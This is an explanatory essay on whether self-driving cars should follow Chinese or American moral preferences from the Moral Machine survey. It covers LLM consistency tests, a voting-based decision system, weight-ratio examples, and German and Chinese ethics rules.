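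Some of the most extreme changes may come from the arithmetic. An exchange rate is one utility divided by another, so it can change sharply when the second is near zero, as the utility of receiving one dollar probably is. But the rate between a human life and a million dollars still varied by a factor of 1.84. The ranking of outcomes was sometimes steadier than the rates. Claude ranked the outcomes about human lives almost identically in every setting, while Qwen's ranking changed considerably.

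*KillBench*, a test by the company White Circle of which people models choose to target, found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models targeted Americans slightly more often than Chinese people. Grok, made by the American company xAI, targeted Chinese people most. These results don't support the idea that models simply favour the country where they were built, though White Circle warns that they may not hold for professions and age groups it didn't test.

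### Do the answers survive rewording?

Small changes in wording change some of a model's answers, though often not many. Jin and colleagues rewrote the opening sentence of their crash stories in five ways and tested two Llama models in 14 languages. Any two versions produced the same choice about 81% of the time. They had set the models to always give the same reply to the same prompt, so the differences in the other 19% must have come from the wording. Some of these changes cancel out in an average, so a model's overall preference for the young may be steadier than its answer to a particular crash. Reversing the order of the two groups mattered less. Every model except GPT-3 kept the same choice at least 94% of the time.

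Trhlik and colleagues compared how rewording a question and changing the task affect a model's choices, using questions such as which of two countries has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording significantly changed the choices in 10% of their comparisons, while changing the task did so in 37%. A model could therefore answer reworded survey questions consistently and still choose differently when writing a news article.

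Further training can also change the answers. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of economic games, one to pursue its own interest and the other to act on rules that everyone could follow. Both still answered that a self-driving car should save more lives. But the self-interested version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when family members would be at risk, while the other's did not. The original GPT-4o's answers consistently put others first, unlike those of the people in Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's study.

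## When would the difference change what a machine does?

If one self-driving car followed Chinese answers and another followed American ones, they would mostly make the same choices. They could differ when two preferences conflict, as when a car must choose between one child and two elderly people, but only if Chinese and American people weigh age against number differently. We can't tell from the published scores whether they do, because Chinese people could hold both preferences less strongly and still weigh them against each other the same way. Lawmakers can also make the question irrelevant, as Germany has done by barring cars from considering age.

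### A machine that takes a vote

The most direct way to turn survey answers into conduct is to let the respondents vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors. Their reasoning was that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles, so a machine could act on society's combined opinion instead. The system works in four steps:

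1. People compare pairs of outcomes, as they did on the website.
2. For each person, software estimates how much weight he or she gives to each of 23 features. These include the number of characters, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are girls, doctors, dogs and so on.
3. The software averages everyone's weights into a single set.
4. In a new emergency, the car uses the average weights to score each possible outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

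The second step relies on a standard model of choice, in which people usually pick the outcome they value more but sometimes don't:

P(person chooses X over Z) = Φ(score of X − score of Z)

Φ again turns the difference into a probability. The third step uses averaging as a shortcut, because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million separate models. The team proved that most common voting rules, applied to the combined model, would count the highest-scoring outcome as a winner. The team intended the vote as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

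The team reports that the shortcut gives the same result as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two outcomes and 95.1% of choices among ten. These accuracy figures don't show whether the models match the people. The team says it can't check this because nobody knows how all 1.3 million visitors would have voted on a new crash.

To test how well people's preferences can be learned, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters with known weights on 20 features, then tried to recover the weights from the voters' choices. The learned models picked the right winner among five options 74.6% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter, and 88.2% of the time with 100. The real visitors made only about 14 comparisons each. The researchers expect many of the resulting errors to cancel out across so many people. Doubling the number of voters in a simpler simulation did raise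 accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%, but averaging can't remove an error that most of the models share.

The published system pools visitors from all countries. To build a Chinese car and an American car, engineers would average each country's visitors separately.

### Halving the weights changes nothing

A version with only two weights is enough to show when the two cars would act differently. Suppose that the car scores the rescue of a group as follows and saves the group with the higher score:

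score = *a* × (lives) + *b* × (young lives)

The table compares three cars with invented weights. The second car's weights are half those of the first, and the third car's weights are in a different ratio.

| Whom to save | *a* = 2, *b* = 3 | *a* = 1, *b* = 1.5 | *a* = 3, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 child or 1 elderly person | child (5 to 2) | child (2.5 to 1) | child (5 to 3) |
| 1 child or 2 elderly people | child (5 to 4) | child (2.5 to 2) | **elderly (6 to 5)** |
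| 2 children or 3 elderly people | children (10 to 6) | children (5 to 3) | children (10 to 9) |
| 1 child or 3 elderly people | elderly (6 to 5) | elderly (3 to 2.5) | elderly (9 to 5) |

The first two cars always agree, because halving both weights halves every score and leaves the higher one higher. The third car differs from them only in the second row. In general, a car saves a smaller group of children from a larger group of elderly people if:

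*b* / *a* > (elderly people / children) − 1

With one child and two elderly people, the child survives if *b* is greater than *a*. When there are at least as many children as elderly people, all three cars save the children, since neither preference favours the elderly.

The people behind the first two cars would still look different in a survey. Suppose one outcome scores 1 point higher than the other for a typical person. By the formula for Φ, she picks it 84% of the time. If all her weights were half as large, the gap would be half a point and she would pick it only 69% of the time. A country of such people would seem much less decided, but a car that always takes the higher score would act the same way. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) make the same point geometrically. If the weights are treated as an arrow, only its direction affects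 the decisions, not its length.

This matters for China and the United States because Chinese visitors favoured both the young and the larger group less strongly than Americans did. If both preferences are weaker by the same proportion, the two cars would make the same choice in every dilemma between children and elderly people.

### Why the published scores cannot supply the ratio

The website's normalised scores do not work as weights. Japan's score for sparing more characters, for example, is 0, which would make *a* zero. A Japanese car would then let five elderly people die to save one child, although Japanese visitors spared the larger group in about 69% of crashes.

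The scores also exaggerate the difference between China and the United States. With up to five people on each side, there are ten ways to set a smaller group of children against a larger group of elderly people. The table shows how many of these choices would differ between the two countries using the normalised scores as weights, and how many would differ using the AMCEs estimated earlier.

| Numbers used as weights | *b* / *a*, United States | *b* / *a*, China | Choices that differ |
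|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised scores | 0.63 / 0.68 = 0.93 | 0.10 / 0.21 = 0.48 | 2 of 10 |
| AMCEs | 0.49 / 0.53 = 0.92 | 0.35 / 0.42 = 0.83 | 0 of 10 |

With the normalised scores, the American car would save two children rather than three elderly people, and three children rather than five elderly people, while the Chinese car would save the elderly people in both cases. With the AMCEs, the two cars would make the same choice in each case. The differences appear because the normalised scores measure each preference from the lowest country's value instead of from zero.

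AMCEs are not the right weights either, so the zero in the table is not a prediction about real cars. The effect for number is an average over crashes with one to four extra characters, and the effect for age comes from replacing a whole group with an older one of the same size, so neither measures the value of a single life or a single young life. Nor does a probability show how much more one life is valued than another. Noothigattu and colleagues note that if society prefers a young patient to an older one 90% of the time, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as much.

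To find the true ratio, researchers would have to fit the same model to individual choices from each country, estimate *a* and *b* in the same units, and report how uncertain the ratio is. They should then check the result against crashes in which age and number conflict. The Moral Machine has fairly few of these, because only one crash in each session of 13, the random one, can set a few children against many elderly people. There are up to about three million random crashes worldwide, but only some involve this conflict, and China's share is unknown.

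### One car for both countries

A carmaker might prefer to sell the same program everywhere, based on the average of all its customers' preferences. The strength of those preferences would then matter, because someone with large weights moves an average further than someone with small ones. If Chinese weights were half as large as American ones, each Chinese customer would have half as much influence on the program as each American customer.

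Feffer and colleagues found that averaging people's preferences can give a minority less than its proportional share of disputed decisions, even when everyone's preferences are equally strong. They modeled a majority and a minority, each of which agrees internally, and looked only at the cases in which the two groups want different things. In their model, the minority wins a smaller share of these disputes when the groups disagree more often. A minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of disputes if the groups disagree about half of all cases, but in only about 13% if they disagree about five cases in six.

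People could also lie about their preferences to pull the average their way. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. A car could instead follow the preferences of a person picked at random for each decision. This would give each group a share of the decisions proportional to its size and remove any reason to lie, but two cars could then treat identical crashes differently.

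These results come from a deliberately simple model, and real Chinese and American preferences overlap far too much to form two separate groups. Still, the results show that averaging is not a neutral way to settle disagreements between populations.

### The rules in Germany and China

Germany took a different route. In 2016, its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives, a consumer advocate and a Catholic bishop. A former constitutional judge led it. The commission's report contains 20 rules, and three of them deal with choices like those in the Moral Machine:

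- Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property.
- Rule 8 says that nobody can program a real choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical dispute.
- Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age or gender. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

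In the two-weight example, Rule 9 sets *b* to zero. The car may not give young lives extra weight, so any difference between Chinese and American views on age no longer affects its choice. It may perhaps still count lives, in which case it saves the two elderly people rather than the one child, whoever its customers are.

The commission draws its reason for Rule 8 from criminal law. In Germany, a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find afterwards, from the circumstances of the case, that he isn't to blame. The commission argues that engineers can't easily turn such judgements into general instructions in advance. The same objection applies to the voting system, which fixes the answer to every case in advance.

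In August 2017, the German federal government promised to make the principles for unavoidable accidents legally binding (Bundesregierung, 2017). Its bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), required cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight those lives by personal features. A committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, recommended passing the bill with amendments, and the act took effect in July 2021.

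China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for automated driving in July 2025, through the artificial intelligence subcommittee of the national ethics committee for science and technology. According to Li Menghan (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, automated systems must give priority to protecting human life, inside and outside the vehicle. When an accident is unavoidable, they should show great respect for life and actively try to minimise harm. An instruction to minimise harm is a reason to consider how many lives are at stake, but it doesn't specify how much a person's age should count.

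Zhang and Woo of Reuters report that the guidelines require developers to prioritise "user safety". This probably doesn't mean putting passengers first, because the guidelines also protect people outside the vehicle. Putting passengers first would fit the Moral Machine results, though, in which Chinese visitors favoured pedestrians less than visitors from almost any other country did.

Public opinion does have a place in the Chinese approach. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) quotes Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, as saying that the development of these systems must fully consider the public's values and ethical concerns. That requirement is much looser than following a survey average, since officials can consider the public's preferences and still decide against them.

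Chinese philosophers disagree about whether cars need this kind of moral programming. Li Dashan argues in *Autonomous Vehicles Without High Order Moral Algorithms* that such programming is meant to make the car an expert driver. Li concludes that the car has to follow traffic law, but that a utilitarian rule for dilemmas is neither necessary nor feasible and would make it a worse driver. Luo and Mei reply in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?* that moral rules are needed to reduce the damage from accidents, make clear who is responsible and earn public trust. They want the government to impose one standard on the whole industry, after broad discussion of its content.

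### Should public preferences decide?

Awad and colleagues, who created the Moral Machine, argue for consulting the public on practical grounds. Self-driving cars can't save lives if people refuse to buy them or allow them on the road. Even if ethicists agreed on the right rules, they argue, that work would be useless if citizens rejected those rules. They also write that public preferences need not be the main basis for policy, but they hope their data will prompt governments to hold inclusive consultations.

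"The Moral Machine Experiment" uses Germany's Rule 9 as its main example. The rule prohibits distinctions based on age, which clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young. According to the paper, a government can still adopt such a rule, but it must be able to explain why children get no special protection and prepare for a strong backlash when a car sacrifices some. On this view, the strength of a preference matters even if it is never programmed into cars. If Chinese people really do favour the young less strongly than Americans do, a rule like Germany's might be somewhat easier to defend in China.

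Noothigattu and colleagues go further by using the combined preferences to make the choice. They cite an argument that a group's moral judgement may be better than any individual's because people's separate mistakes cancel out. This works only if the mistakes are separate, because averaging does not remove a prejudice that most people share. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that people may base their choices on personal desires and prejudices rather than on equality or justice.

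Many philosophers reject the whole approach. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that it treats survey answers as if they were moral facts. Matching the survey perfectly would not show that a car acts ethically, because facts about what people prefer cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. LaCroix also cites Etienne's objection that the voting system rests on what people find acceptable instead of what is fair or right, and that their opinions may change quickly.

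This is a strong objection to the view that a vote reveals the right answer. It is weaker against the view that voting is a fair way to settle disagreements, since democracies pass laws by majority without claiming that the majority is always right. But the vote has to be fair, and the Moral Machine's was far from it. Its visitors were self-selected, mostly young men, and couldn't choose equal treatment in the crash scenarios. A car trained on those choices would favour executives over homeless people, even though users most often chose to treat people of different status equally when the site let them set their preferences directly.

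Other critics think that some questions should never be decided by vote. *What should AI see?* (2022) argues that merely programming a car to tell athletes from homeless people could violate basic human rights. It also describes a dilemma in which following each region's preferences may lead to moral relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on where one is, while following the majority's preferences everywhere may lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Programming Chinese and American cars differently would raise the first problem, and programming them the same way would raise the second.

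The same paper discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jason Millar, who imagines a child running in front of a car as it approaches a tunnel. Either the child or the passenger will die. Millar thinks the decision shouldn't belong to the engineer or the manufacturer and should reflect the individuality of the people involved. This would avoid imposing a national average on anyone, but the child would have no more say than under the other schemes.

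Legal rules and voting can also work together. Noothigattu and colleagues say the most important next step for their system is to add ethical and legal principles, so that the vote decides only what those principles leave open. Germany's rules would exclude age, gender and fitness from the vote. The vote could still cover how much to favour people who cross legally and, as far as the law allows, how to divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. Chinese and American visitors seem to differ on both questions, but the size of those gaps is much less certain than the size of the gap on age.
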